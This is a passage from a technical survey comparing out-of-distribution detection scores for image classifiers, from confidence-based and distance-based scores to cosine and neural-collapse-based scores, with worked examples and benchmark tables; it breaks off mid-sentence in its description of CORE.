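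The feature (10, 8) in the same network lies 38.7° from the cat weight vector, about twice as far as (3, 1), and is much closer in direction to the cat–dog boundary. But its logits are 20, 16 and −17, so the gap between cat and dog is again 4, and MSP is 98.2% for both features. MaxLogit and Energy do worse, since both are about 20 for the poorly aligned feature and about 6 for the well-aligned one.

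Zhang and Xiang (2023), in *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured the two factors separately. They used the largest cosine between the feature and a class weight vector as one score (MaxCosine) and the length of the feature as another (MaxNorm). They ignored the lengths of the weight vectors, which are almost equal after training. Their combined score, DML, is a weighted sum of the two. They chose the weight using images of random noise.

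They trained networks on CIFAR-100 with three losses. Focal loss gives more weight to images whose correct class receives a low probability, and centre loss pulls features towards their class mean. They also compared an ordinary linear last layer with one that computes logits from cosines alone. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over six OOD datasets.

| Last layer | Loss | MaxCosine | MaxNorm | MaxLogit | DML |
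|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Cross-entropy | 81.78 | 56.93 | 80.96 | 82.34 |
| Linear | Focal | 81.52 | 43.85 | 80.18 | 83.14 |
| Linear | Centre | 78.96 | 64.88 | 78.98 | 80.34 |
| Cosine | Cross-entropy | 84.14 | 76.39 | 82.53 | 85.34 |
| Cosine | Focal | 90.90 | 69.85 | 83.41 | 89.38 |
| Cosine | Centre | 77.40 | 89.85 | 89.62 | 89.86 |

With a linear last layer, the angle carries most of the useful information. Length alone is close to guessing, and with focal loss it is worse than guessing because OOD features tend to be longer. Dropping length from MaxLogit therefore usually helps a little. In the bottom row, however, length works far better than the cosine, so the usefulness of each factor depends on how the network was trained.

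In *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tried something similar on already trained networks. They removed the constants and scaled all weight vectors and features to length one. Classification accuracy hardly changed. The AUROC rose from 77.4% to 79.8% on a CIFAR-100 Wide ResNet but fell from 80.3% to 75.0% on a CIFAR-100 DenseNet. Discarding length can therefore make detection worse overall, even with ordinary training.

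### Training that does not reward length

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, traced overconfidence to the training loss. Once the network classifies a training image correctly, scaling up all the logits by the same factor can still lower the cross-entropy, which raises the network's confidence without changing its prediction. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the average length of the logit vector kept growing during training, both for CIFAR-10 images and for images of house numbers.

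Their remedy, LogitNorm, divides the logits by the length of the logit vector, ‖f‖, before computing the loss:

loss = −log [ exp(f_y/(τ‖f‖)) / Σₖ exp(fₖ/(τ‖f‖)) ],

where y is the correct class and τ is a constant. Scaling the logits no longer changes the loss, so only their direction matters. The constant has to be small, because with ten classes and τ = 1 even a perfect direction leaves a loss of at least about 0.80. Wei and colleagues used 0.04 for CIFAR-10. At test time, MSP uses the logits as they are, without dividing by their length.

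In one example from the LogitNorm paper, a network trained with cross-entropy gives an MSP of 1.0 to both an ID image and an OOD image. After training with LogitNorm, the values are 0.66 and 0.14. Averaged over six OOD datasets, LogitNorm lowered MSP's FPR95 from 49.5% to 15.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.8% to 58.5% on CIFAR-100. The improvement on CIFAR-100 varied across the OOD datasets and was less than one percentage point for the scenes in Places365.

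Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, found that the length of the logit vector is roughly proportional to the length of the feature, so LogitNorm in effect divides by the feature's distance from the origin. In their networks, this squeezed the features into a few directions and drew them towards the origin. It also lowered classification accuracy and made some post-hoc scores worse, whereas Wei and colleagues had reported that LogitNorm preserved accuracy.

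Their extension, ELogitNorm, instead divides the logits by the feature's average distance to the decision boundaries between the predicted class and each other class. For the feature (3, 1), the distances are 1.41 to the cat–dog boundary and 2.85 to the cat–horse boundary, so the divisor is 2.13. Lengthening the feature still brings little benefit, because the distances grow along with the logits. The method has no constant to tune.

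On ImageNet with ResNet-50, ELogitNorm raised MSP's AUROC on far-OOD data from 85.2% to 93.2%, compared with 91.5% for LogitNorm. On near-OOD data, ELogitNorm raised the average AUROC only from 76.0% to 76.9%, with a gain of 3.3 points on NINCO and a loss of 1.6 points on SSB-hard. The loss is hard to interpret because many SSB-hard images show ImageNet classes.

On CIFAR-10, the choice of training loss mattered more than the choice of score. After ordinary training, the far-OOD AUROC of six post-hoc scores ranged from 86.5% to 93.2%. After training with ELogitNorm, all six were between 96.6% and 96.9%, including MSP and a nearest-neighbour distance. An engineer who can retrain the network may therefore gain more from changing the loss than from replacing MSP, but one given a finished network does not have that option.

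### Clipping and rescaling the feature

Several methods alter a trained network's feature before the last layer turns it into logits, then usually compute the Energy score. For example, a feature might have four entries, (6, 3, 1, 0).

- **ReAct** replaces every entry above a cap with the cap. With a cap of 4, the feature becomes (4, 3, 1, 0). This stops a few extreme entries from producing a high score. The cap comes from the training data.
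- **ASH**, in its most common version, keeps only the largest entries and sets the others to zero. It then multiplies the survivors by exp(sum of all entries / sum of the survivors). If two entries survive, the factor is exp(10/9) = 3.04, and the feature becomes (18.2, 9.1, 0, 0).
- **SCALE** uses the same kind of factor but keeps every entry, which gives (18.2, 9.1, 3.0, 0).

The factor is larger when the total is spread over many entries. For (3, 3, 2, 2), which also adds up to 10, it is exp(10/6) = 5.29. SCALE changes the feature's length but not its direction, so it is in effect a new way of measuring length. ReAct and ASH change the direction as well. Demirel and colleagues also combine ORA with activation clipping.

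These methods work very well on some networks and fail completely on others. *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) tested them on several ImageNet classifiers. The table gives the average FPR95, in percent, over five far-OOD datasets.

| Network | MSP | Energy | ReAct | ASH | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65.5 | 59.1 | 34.6 | 25.9 | 24.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 78.1 | 50.3 | 51.6 | 54.5 | 49.0 |
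| Swin-B | 61.3 | 78.5 | 59.4 | 99.5 | 97.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 67.1 | 80.5 | 59.1 | 99.0 | 98.7 |

On ResNet-50, SCALE accepts fewer than half as many OOD images as Energy. But on Swin-B and EfficientNet-B0, ASH and SCALE accept nearly all OOD images, and Energy performs worse than MSP. ASH has an AUROC of 16.5% on Swin-B, so it usually scores OOD images higher than ID images.

Hassan and colleagues attribute the failures to differences in design, especially a different way of normalising activations and smoother activation functions, but their own results leave the cause uncertain. ConvNeXt-B has both features, yet ASH and SCALE perform about as well as Energy on it. When they trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with three other activation functions, SCALE's FPR95 stayed between 16% and 25%. Until the cause is known, engineers have to test these methods on the network they plan to use.

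DAVIS, Hassan and colleagues' method, starts one step earlier. In many image classifiers, each entry of the feature is the average of a small grid of activations. A 7-by-7 grid with one 49 and 48 zeros has the same average, 1, as a grid full of ones. DAVIS replaces the average with the largest activation, or adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average. With a multiplier of 0.5, the first grid gives 4.5 and the second gives 1. Hassan and colleagues choose the multiplier using ID images with added noise, so they need no OOD data.

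Combined with SCALE, DAVIS lowered FPR95 from 24.8% to 22.8% on ResNet-50 and from 98.7% to 47.0% on EfficientNet-B0. On Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B, DAVIS worked best with a nearest-neighbour distance instead of a confidence score. It adds less than 0.1% to ResNet-50's computation. It doesn't apply directly to early vision transformers, which don't build their feature by averaging a grid.

### The case for using confidence alone

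MSP, MaxLogit, Energy and GEN need no training data or stored statistics, and they add negligible computation. For 1,000 classes, Energy takes 1,000 exponentials and a sum, while the last layer of ResNet-50 alone takes about two million multiplications. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on plant diseases, switched from MSP to Energy on a finished network by replacing only the scoring function. When an engineer updates the classifier, only the threshold has to be recomputed, and this still requires some ID inputs.

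Some users can compute only confidence-based scores. Liu, Lochman and Zach point out that commercial classifiers are often black boxes with confidential training data. If the provider returns only probabilities, a customer can compute MSP and GEN but not Energy or MaxLogit, because probabilities determine the logits only up to a constant added to all of them. The customer also cannot compute a distance to the training features or an angle in feature space.

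These scores can outperform those that use more information. In tests by Hassan and colleagues on Swin-B, GEN had an average FPR95 of 49.6%, against 69.1% for a nearest-neighbour distance that stores training features. Liu, Lochman and Zach also give a theoretical reason to expect little loss from using only the logits, since under neural collapse the features contain very little information beyond them.

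That reasoning applies best to the training images. An OOD image's feature can differ from theirs in ways that do not affect the logits. ResNet-50's features have 2,048 entries, but its last layer produces only 1,000 logits, so a feature can move any distance in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing the logits or any score computed from them.

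## Scores that measure distance to the training data

Distance-based scores compare a new input's features with those the network produced for its training data, so they can detect changes in the features that leave the logits unchanged.

### The Mahalanobis score

Straight-line distance treats all directions alike, although features usually vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose that in the small network for cats, dogs and horses, the first entry of the feature has a variance of 1 within each class, the second has a variance of 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated. The features (4, 0) and (3, 1) both lie 1 away from the average cat feature, (3, 0). But a deviation of 1 is one standard deviation in the first entry and two in the second, so (3, 1) is more unusual for a cat. The squared Mahalanobis distance divides each squared deviation by the variance of that entry, which gives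 1 for (4, 0) and 4 for (3, 1).

When the entries are correlated, the squared distance from a feature z to class c is

d_c(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

where μ_c is the average training feature of the class and Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each entry and the covariance of each pair. The score is −min d_c, the negative distance to the nearest class. For (3, 1), the squared distances are 4 to cat, 25 to dog and 84.25 to horse, so the score is −4.

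All classes share one Σ, computed from the deviations of all training features from their own class means. ImageNet has only about 1,281 training images per class, too few to estimate an invertible 2,048-by-2,048 matrix for each class from ResNet-50 features. Sharing Σ means assuming that every class forms a Gaussian cloud of the same shape and size.

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, credit the Mahalanobis score to Kimin Lee and colleagues, who applied it in 2018 to features from several layers. That version needed one weight per layer, which its inventors fitted on both ID and OOD images, according to Lee and Kang. Researchers now generally use only the penultimate layer, so the score has no parameters to tune.

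### Subtracting a background distance

Relative Mahalanobis, which Jie Ren and colleagues proposed in 2021, is meant to improve the detection of near-OOD inputs. It fits one more Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring their labels, and subtracts the distance to it:

score = −min [d_c(z) − d₀(z)], with d₀(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (z − μ).

Here μ is the ID mean and Σ₀ is the covariance around it. The difference measures how much better a single class fits the feature than the training data as a whole.

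Suppose the features of the small network had a third entry, unrelated to the other two, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1 in every class. A value of 5 in that entry would add 25 to an image's distance from every class and to its background distance, so the relative score would not change.

The same cancellation happens in any network. After rescaling by Σ, the subtraction removes everything outside the subspace spanned by the differences between class means. With 1,000 classes, that subspace has at most 999 dimensions, so the subtraction removes at least 1,049 of ResNet-50's 2,048 directions. For a near-OOD image, such as a camel given to a classifier trained on horses, those directions may contribute little but noise. But a picture of a texture may differ from the training data in exactly those directions, so removing them would discard useful evidence.

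Müller and Hein's averages over 44 ImageNet networks fit this account. On the near-OOD datasets, relative Mahalanobis had an FPR95 of 58.8%, compared with 62.5% for the plain score. On the far-OOD datasets, the relative score was slightly worse, at 30.5% compared with 29.1%.

### Nearest neighbours and ViM

The k-nearest-neighbour score makes no Gaussian assumption. It is the negative distance from a new feature to its k-th nearest neighbour among the stored features of the training images. Yiyou Sun and colleagues (2022) first scale all features to length one. Müller and Hein use k = 1,000 for ImageNet, as Sun and colleagues suggest. A large k keeps a few odd training images from making an unusual input seem familiar.

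This score can also handle a class that forms two separate clusters. The class mean lies between the clusters, perhaps where there are no training images, and a Mahalanobis score would rate that empty region as typical of the class.

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines a distance with the logits. Haoqi Wang and colleagues proposed it in 2022. It works as follows:

1. Move the origin of feature space to the point where all the logits are zero, or as close to zero as possible.
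2. Find the directions in which the training features vary most. For ResNet-50, Müller and Hein keep 1,000 of the 2,048.
3. Take the part of the new feature that lies outside these directions, called the residual r, and multiply its length by a constant α. This constant makes the average result on the training data equal to the average largest logit.
4. Add the result to the logits as if it belonged to one more class, and apply softmax. The probability of the extra class indicates how likely the input is to be OOD.

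For the logits (6, 2, −3), a virtual logit of 1 gives the extra class a probability of 0.7%, and a virtual logit of 7 gives it 73%. This probability depends only on the virtual logit minus the Energy score, so ViM ranks inputs by Energy − α‖r‖. ViM is therefore a confidence-based score with a penalty for features that lie outside the main directions of the training data, whereas relative Mahalanobis cancels much of the contribution from directions that don't separate the classes.

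### Why plain Mahalanobis failed on many ImageNet networks

Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis score did very well on one vision transformer but much worse on others that classified equally well. To find out why, Müller and Hein compared that transformer, which had been trained with a recipe called augreg, with a SwinV2-B network. SwinV2-B was more accurate at classification (87.1% against 84.5%), but with the Mahalanobis score it accepted 58.2% of the NINCO images, compared with 31.3% for the augreg network.

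The cause was the length of the features. Nearly all vectors drawn from a high-dimensional Gaussian have about the same length. For example, a vector of 1,024 independent entries with mean 0 and variance 1 has a length of about 32, and rarely differs from that by more than a few percent. Müller and Hein drew samples from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2-B's features, and the lengths of the samples were as uniform as expected. The lengths of the real training features varied far more, both between classes and within them.

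The classes also differed in spread. Müller and Hein took the relative difference between each class's variance and the shared variance, squared it, and averaged over classes and directions. The average was 0.26 for SwinV2-B, a typical difference of about 51%, and 0.05 for the augreg network, or about 22%.

On SwinV2-B, short features had small Mahalanobis distances whether the image was ID or OOD. To test this, Müller and Hein changed the length of the OOD features without changing the ID features. The detector accepted none of the OOD features when their length was doubled, and all of them when it was halved or when they were replaced with the zero vector.

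The zero vector can count as typical, odd as that seems, because of how distance adds up across directions. The way Σ is computed makes the average squared distance from a training feature to its own class mean equal to the number of entries, 1,024. A typical photograph builds up this distance from modest deviations in all 1,024 directions. The zero vector deviates from a class mean in only one direction, so its squared distance is below the training average unless that deviation exceeds 32 standard deviations.

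This matters for blank or nearly uniform images, which often produce short features. Bitterwolf and colleagues devised 17 simple tests with synthetic images of this kind, and a detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images. Plain Mahalanobis failed ten of the tests on SwinV2-B. Rejecting images with short features would not be a general solution, however, because natural OOD photographs often had longer features than ImageNet photographs.

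### Mahalanobis++

Müller and Hein fix this by dividing every feature by its length, z/‖z‖. They then compute the class means and Σ from the scaled training features, and scale new features the same way. On SwinV2-B, this reduced the mismatch in variance from 0.26 to 0.12 and the number of failed synthetic tests from ten to none. FPR95 on NINCO fell from 58.2% to 31.3%.

The table gives the average FPR95, in percent, over the five OOD datasets of OpenOOD's ImageNet suite. "++" means the features were scaled to length one.

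| Network | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Relative | Relative++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 41.6 | 26.7 | 36.9 | 30.6 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 25.0 | 21.0 | 25.9 | 24.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 49.5 | 52.0 | 62.5 | 70.4 |
| ResNet-50, supervised contrastive | 95.5 | 44.5 | 90.2 | 63.7 |
| ViT-B/16, augreg | 25.7 | 28.3 | 30.8 | 31.5 |
| ViT-B/16, augreg2 | 54.2 | 38.2 | 47.0 | 39.1 |
| Average of 44 networks | 42.5 | 34.9 | 41.8 | 38.9 |

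Scaling improved the Mahalanobis score on 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the exceptions are augreg transformers, whose feature lengths were already fairly uniform. The third is an ordinary ResNet-50, on which scaling lowered FPR95 from 75.5% to 65.4% on near-OOD data but raised it from 32.2% to 43.0% on far-OOD data.

The two ViT-B/16 rows show how much plain Mahalanobis depends on details of training. Both networks started from the same pretrained weights and differ only in their final training on ImageNet, which used different learning rates and image alterations. The augreg2 network is slightly more accurate, but plain Mahalanobis accepts more than twice as many OOD images on it as on the other network. An engineer therefore cannot tell from accuracy whether the plain score will work.

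Scaling improved the score most on the ResNet-50 with supervised contrastive training (SCL), where the plain score had accepted nearly every OOD image. SCL compares only the directions of its vectors, so it probably leaves feature lengths poorly controlled. An earlier method, SSD+, by Vikash Sehwag and colleagues (2021), already used scaled features with contrastive training. It groups the features into clusters and measures the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster. Müller and Hein added evidence that scaling also helps networks trained without it.

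In one reported comparison, SSD+ on a ResNet-50 accepted 65.7% to 67.8% of NINCO images as in-distribution, depending on the number of clusters, while Mahalanobis++ on a large ConvNeXtV2 accepted 18.4%. Most of that gap probably comes from the difference between the networks, because Mahalanobis++ accepted 59.6% on another contrastively trained ResNet-50.

Scaling also helps on small images. Müller and Hein tested it on eight CIFAR-100 networks, and it lowered FPR95 on all of them, from 52.5% to 44.1% on average. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier say plain Mahalanobis performs well at this scale and attribute its poor performance on ImageNet to the geometry of the raw features. But plain Mahalanobis can also do poorly on small images. In *MahaVar*, Kim and Yoon (2026) measured an average AUROC of only 66.9% for it on a CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, against 82.8% for Mahalanobis++.

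### Distance on unit vectors is angle

Once features have length one, distances and angles are closely related. For two unit vectors a and b with an angle θ between them,

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2a·b = 2 − 2 cos θ.

For unit-length features, a cosine of 0.8 gives a squared distance of 0.4, and a cosine of 0.9 gives 0.2. A smaller distance means a larger cosine, so the k-th nearest neighbour is also the training feature with the k-th largest cosine. Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour score therefore depends only on the angle, measured at the origin, between the input's feature and that neighbour.

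The mean μ_c of a class's unit vectors is shorter than one if the vectors point in different directions. The squared distance from a unit-length input vector to this mean is 1 + ‖μ_c‖² − 2‖μ_c‖ cos θ_c, where θ_c is the angle between them. If all class means have the same length, the distance to the nearest one ranks inputs by angle alone. Otherwise the ranking also depends on the spread of each class, because a tightly packed class has a longer mean.

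Mahalanobis++ also differs from an angle because it uses the covariance. Two features at the same angle to a class mean can have different Mahalanobis distances if one deviates in a direction where the training features hardly vary. Kim and Yoon tested how much the covariance adds on three ImageNet networks, a ResNet-50, a Swin-B and a ViT-B. Plain Mahalanobis had an average AUROC of 80.2%. With scaled features, the average was 87.4% for straight-line distance to the class means, which doesn't use the covariance, and 87.8% for Mahalanobis++.

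The covariance may matter more in Müller and Hein's tests on NINCO, where a cosine to one reference vector per class had an FPR95 about ten points higher than Mahalanobis++ on average. The nearest-neighbour score also did worse than Mahalanobis++ on their 44 networks, with an average FPR95 of 48.9% against 34.9%. Both scores use scaled features, but they differ in the covariance and the choice of reference points, so this comparison cannot separate the two effects.

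The point from which the angle is measured can matter even more. Neural collapse describes angles at the ID mean μ, which suggests subtracting μ before scaling the features to length one. Kim and Yoon tried this with Mahalanobis++. It made almost no difference on Swin-B and ViT-B, but on ResNet-50 it lowered the average AUROC from 87.1% to 78.7%. ResNet-50's features are never negative, and its ID mean lies 21.5 from the origin, compared with about 2 for the other two networks. They suspect this is the reason but leave a full explanation to future work. ORA also measures its angle at the ID mean, but it does not scale features to length one or use a covariance matrix, so the result does not carry over directly.

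### Using the distances to all classes

Mahalanobis++ computes the distance to every class and then discards all but the smallest. Kim and Yoon found useful information in the others. An ID image is typically close to one class and about equally far from the rest, while for an OOD image the nearest class stands out less. MahaVar therefore adds the variance of the distances over the classes:

score = −min d_c + α Var(d_c),

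where the distances are those of Mahalanobis++ and α is a constant. Suppose that one image has squared distances of 2, 11 and 11 to three classes, and another has 2, 5 and 5. Mahalanobis++ cannot tell them apart. The variances are 18 and 2, so with α = 0.05 the MahaVar scores are −1.1 and −1.9, and the second image is more likely to be rejected.

Under neural collapse, the variance has a simple meaning. For straight-line distances from a unit feature to C equally spaced class means, each of length R and with an average of zero, Kim and Yoon show that

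Var(d_c) = 4R²ρ/(C − 1),

where ρ is the share of the feature's squared length that lies in the subspace spanned by the class means. MahaVar thus favours features inside that subspace, much as ViM penalises features outside the main training directions. On average, ρ was higher for ID than for OOD images in all 22 combinations of network and dataset in which the feature had at least as many entries as there were classes.

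Adding the variance raised the average AUROC on the three ImageNet networks from 87.8% to 88.6%. The gain was 1.2 points on both ResNet-50 and Swin-B but only 0.3 on ViT-B. ViT-B's features have 768 entries, too few for 1,000 class means to be equally spaced. On ResNet-50, the variance over the 100 nearest classes gave no improvement, so the benefit came from the distant classes too. Used alone, the variance had an AUROC of only 59.9%. On a CIFAR-10 network, adding it lowered the AUROC on house numbers from 90.2% to 85.2%.

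MahaVar's other weakness is its constant, α. Kim and Yoon chose it using OOD validation images and got 0.05, 0.1 and 0.07 for the three networks. They acknowledge that such images are rarely available in deployment. The right value also depends on the scale of the rescaled features. If the features double in length, the squared distances grow fourfold and the variance sixteenfold, so α has to be divided by four to keep the same ranking.

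VarRatio, the score that Lee and Kang used as their untuned baseline, avoids this by taking a ratio:

VarRatio = log min d_c − log Var(d_c).

Here a higher value means "more OOD". The two images in the example score −2.20 and 0. Doubling the lengths lowers every score by 2 log 2, so the ranking doesn't change. The variance in the formula could be raised to a power other than one. Lee and Kang fixed the power at one and found that tuning it, even on the test sets, barely improved the results.

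VarRatio had a higher AUROC than Mahalanobis++ on 16 of Lee and Kang's 17 networks. Kim and Yoon tested Var(d_c)/min d_c, which ranks inputs in the same order as VarRatio. On ResNet-50 it reached 88.4%, compared with 88.2% for MahaVar with its tuned constant. They warn that the ratio could become unstable when the nearest distance is close to zero.

### What each score has to store

The scores need very different amounts of storage. The table gives rough figures for a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features, 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training images, at four bytes per number.

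| Score | Stored in addition to the classifier | Numbers | Memory | Uses training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, Mahalanobis++, VarRatio | Class means and one covariance matrix | 6.2 million | 25 MB | Yes |
| MahaVar | The same, plus α | 6.2 million | 25 MB | Yes |
| Relative Mahalanobis | The same as Mahalanobis, plus the ID mean and a second covariance matrix | 10.4 million | 42 MB | Yes |
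| Nearest neighbours | All training features | 2.6 billion | 10.5 GB | No |
| ViM | The main directions and α | 2.0 million | 8 MB | No |

The nearest-neighbour score needs about 400 times as much memory as Mahalanobis++. Storing only a sample of the training features reduces the memory needed. In Müller and Hein's tests, NNGuide, which multiplies a nearest-neighbour score by Energy, stores 1% of the features, or about 105 MB.

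All these scores require a pass through the training data, and a new one whenever somebody retrains the network.

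## Scores that measure cosine similarity to class directions

Scaling features to length one makes distance to a class mean behave much like an angle. Cosine scores use the angle directly, comparing a feature's direction with one direction per class, usually that of the class mean or the class weight vector. They can be computed without a covariance matrix. For a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes, the class means take up 8 MB, while the weight vectors need no extra storage because they are already part of the classifier.

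### Replacing the logits with cosines

An early version changes the network. Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, built a last layer that computes only cosines. The probability of class k is

pₖ = exp(s cos θₖ) / Σⱼ exp(s cos θⱼ),

where θₖ is the angle between the feature and the weight vector of class k, and s is a positive scale. Without s, the network could never be confident, because cosines lie between −1 and 1. With ten classes, the largest possible probability would be 45%. A small extra branch of the network computes s from the feature, so s can differ from image to image. Training uses cross-entropy as usual.

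The detection score is the largest cosine, without s. The length of the feature can affect the network's confidence through s, but not the detection score. The score also has no constant to tune, which was the main aim of the design.

The new layer slightly lowers classification accuracy. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 78.5% for a Wide ResNet and from 77.0% to 75.7% for a DenseNet. On CIFAR-10, neither network lost more than 0.3 points. Techapanurak and colleagues suggest keeping a standard network for classification where the lost accuracy matters, but then every image has to pass through two networks. With cross-entropy, detection improved only modestly, by about two points of AUROC in Zhang and Xiang's CIFAR-100 tests.

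### Cosines to the class means

Class Typical Matching (CTM), by Nguyen and colleagues, works on a finished network. Its score is the largest cosine between the feature and a class mean μₖ:

CTM(z) = maxₖ cos(μₖ, z).

Demirel and colleagues describe another score, P-Cos, as the cosine similarity between features and class means, and credit it to Galil and colleagues. If P-Cos takes the largest of these cosines, it has the same formula as CTM.

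R-Cos, which Bitterwolf and colleagues tested, makes the comparison relative by applying softmax to the cosines:

R-Cos(z) = maxₖ exp(cos(μₖ, z)) / Σⱼ exp(cos(μⱼ, z)).

Some related scores also divide the cosines by a temperature. The table applies these formulas to three features in the small network for cats, dogs and horses.

| Feature | Cosine to cat | Cosine to dog | Cosine to horse | CTM | R-Cos | MSP |
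|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 0.949 | 0.316 | −0.707 | 0.949 | 0.581 | 98.2% |
| (6, 2) | 0.949 | 0.316 | −0.707 | 0.949 | 0.581 | 99.97% |
| (10, 8) | 0.781 | 0.625 | −0.908 | 0.781 | 0.490 | 98.2% |

Both cosine scores ignore the doubling, and they rate the third feature, which lies almost between cat and dog, below the first.

R-Cos doesn't change if every cosine rises by the same amount. This can help with networks such as ResNet-50, whose features are never negative and therefore have a positive cosine with every class mean. But R-Cos, like MSP, falls when two known classes look alike.

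Nguyen and colleagues also tried the class weight vectors in place of the class means. The table gives the average AUROC, in percent, over six OOD datasets.

| Network | Unmodified network | Cosine to weight vectors | Cosine to class means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.3 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.4 | 79.8 | 87.0 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.6 | 94.4 | 96.4 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 75.0 | 89.1 |

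On CIFAR-100, the class means did far better than the weight vectors. A likely reason is that neural collapse aligns a class's weight vector with μ_c − μ, the class mean measured from the ID mean, whereas CTM measures angles at the origin. Even in a fully collapsed network, a training feature would point in exactly the same direction as its class mean, but generally not in the same direction as its class's weight vector. The drop from 80.3% to 75.0% on the DenseNet may come as much from measuring angles at the origin as from discarding length.

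Nguyen and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. They compare two slight changes to the last layer, one that makes the network less certain at a class mean and one that makes it less certain about the input. The similarity between these changes is the cosine between the input's feature and the class mean, multiplied by a factor that depends on the predicted probabilities. This factor is 1 for a completely certain prediction and about 0.7 when the probability splits evenly between two of many classes. Taken literally, the argument supports using this product as the score rather than the cosine alone.

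CTM and the nearest-neighbour score performed similarly on small images. On CIFAR-100, CTM had an FPR95 of 41.8%, compared with 42.3% for the nearest-neighbour score. The nearest-neighbour score was slightly better on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, CTM's FPR95 was 15.4 points lower, and CTM stores 1,000 vectors, whereas the nearest-neighbour score stores over a million.

Cosine scores are also good at rejecting blank images. Bitterwolf and colleagues ran their 17 synthetic tests on 26 networks. ViM, Mahalanobis distance and relative Mahalanobis each failed more than one test on at least 21 networks, but the plain cosine and R-Cos did so on only seven. On a ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet-1K, Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey image, while the cosine score accepted none. The short features of blank images affect the Mahalanobis score but not the cosine, which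 doesn't depend on length. On NINCO's natural photographs, only the cosine scores and relative Mahalanobis improved on MSP fairly consistently across networks.

### NCI and the predicted class's weight vector

Liu and Qin derived their score, NCI (Neural Collapse Inspired), from the alignment that neural collapse produces between training features and class weight vectors. In the limit,

z − μ → λw_c, with λ = ‖μ_c − μ‖ / ‖w_c‖,

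so the angle between z − μ and w_c shrinks to zero for training images. The first part of NCI measures this angle for the predicted class c:

pScore(z) = ‖w_c‖ cos(w_c, z − μ).

The factor ‖w_c‖ lets features deviate further when their class has a long weight vector, because such classes tend to have larger decision regions. The full score adds a measure of length:

NCI(z) = pScore(z) + α‖z‖₁,

where ‖z‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the feature's entries. Liu and Qin choose α from four values between 0.0001 and 0.1, using images of random noise. NCI takes no longer to compute than MSP.

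In the small network, the feature (3, 1) has a pScore of 1.86 and an L1 norm of 4, while (10, 8) has a pScore of 1.53 and an L1 norm of 18. With α = 0.01, the better-aligned feature, (3, 1), has the higher NCI score, 1.90 against 1.71. With α = 0.1, (10, 8) scores higher, 3.33 against 2.26. A badly chosen α can therefore bring back the overconfidence that using the angle had removed.

Liu and Qin tested the parts of NCI separately on an ImageNet ResNet-50. The table gives the average AUROC over OpenOOD's five OOD datasets.

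| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Distance from z − μ to λw_c | 75.2% |
| Cosine between z − μ and w_c | 83.3% |
| pScore | 84.4% |
| L1 norm alone | 78.9% |
| NCI (pScore plus L1 norm) | 88.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 82.4% |
| Nearest neighbours plus L1 norm | 86.4% |

The angle worked much better than the distance. The distance needs an estimate of λ, which Liu and Qin consider unreliable when training stops before collapse is complete. The L1 norm then added about four points to both pScore and the nearest-neighbour score. The gains were smaller on other networks, at 2.1 points on a Swin v2, 0.4 on a ViT-B/16 and zero on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18.

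### NECO and the main training subspace

NECO, which Ben Ammar and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses another consequence of neural collapse. The C class means, measured from the ID mean, add up to zero when the classes have equal size, so they span at most C − 1 dimensions. As training features converge to these means, their variation around the ID mean becomes confined to that subspace. An OOD feature can have a large component outside it.

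NECO finds the d directions in which the training features vary most and projects the new feature onto them. In the form that Liu and Qin give, the score is

NECO(z) = MaxLogit(z) · ‖Pz‖ / ‖z‖,

where Pz is the projection. The projection is perpendicular to the remainder, z − Pz, so the three vectors form a right-angled triangle with z as its longest side. The ratio ‖Pz‖/‖z‖ is therefore the cosine of the angle between the feature and the subspace.

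Suppose the small network's features had a third entry that hardly varied in training, so that the main subspace was spanned by the first two. The feature (3, 1, 0) lies inside the subspace and has a ratio of 1. The feature (3, 1, 3) makes an angle of 43.5° with the subspace and has a ratio of √10/√19 = 0.73. If the last layer ignores the third entry, both features have a largest logit of 6, but their NECO scores are 6 and 4.4.

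Unlike the angles in CTM and NCI, NECO's angle involves no particular class. A feature halfway between the cat and dog class means lies inside the subspace and gets a ratio of 1, so only the logit can lower its score. Liu and Qin see this as NECO's main weakness. In their tests on the ImageNet ResNet-50, NECO had an average AUROC of 85.9%, compared with 84.0% for Energy and 88.6% for NCI. On CIFAR-10, all three were between 90.0% and 90.5%.

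### CORE and the rest of the feature

Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, split each feature into a part along the predicted class's weight vector and a part perpendicular to it:

z∥ = (z·w_c / ‖w_c‖²) w_c, z⊥ = z − z∥.

The logit of the predicted class depends only on z∥. Yang and colleagues found that within a class, the perpendicular parts of ID features tend to point in a common direction. CORE stores the average of these directions for each class, m_c, and scores a new input by

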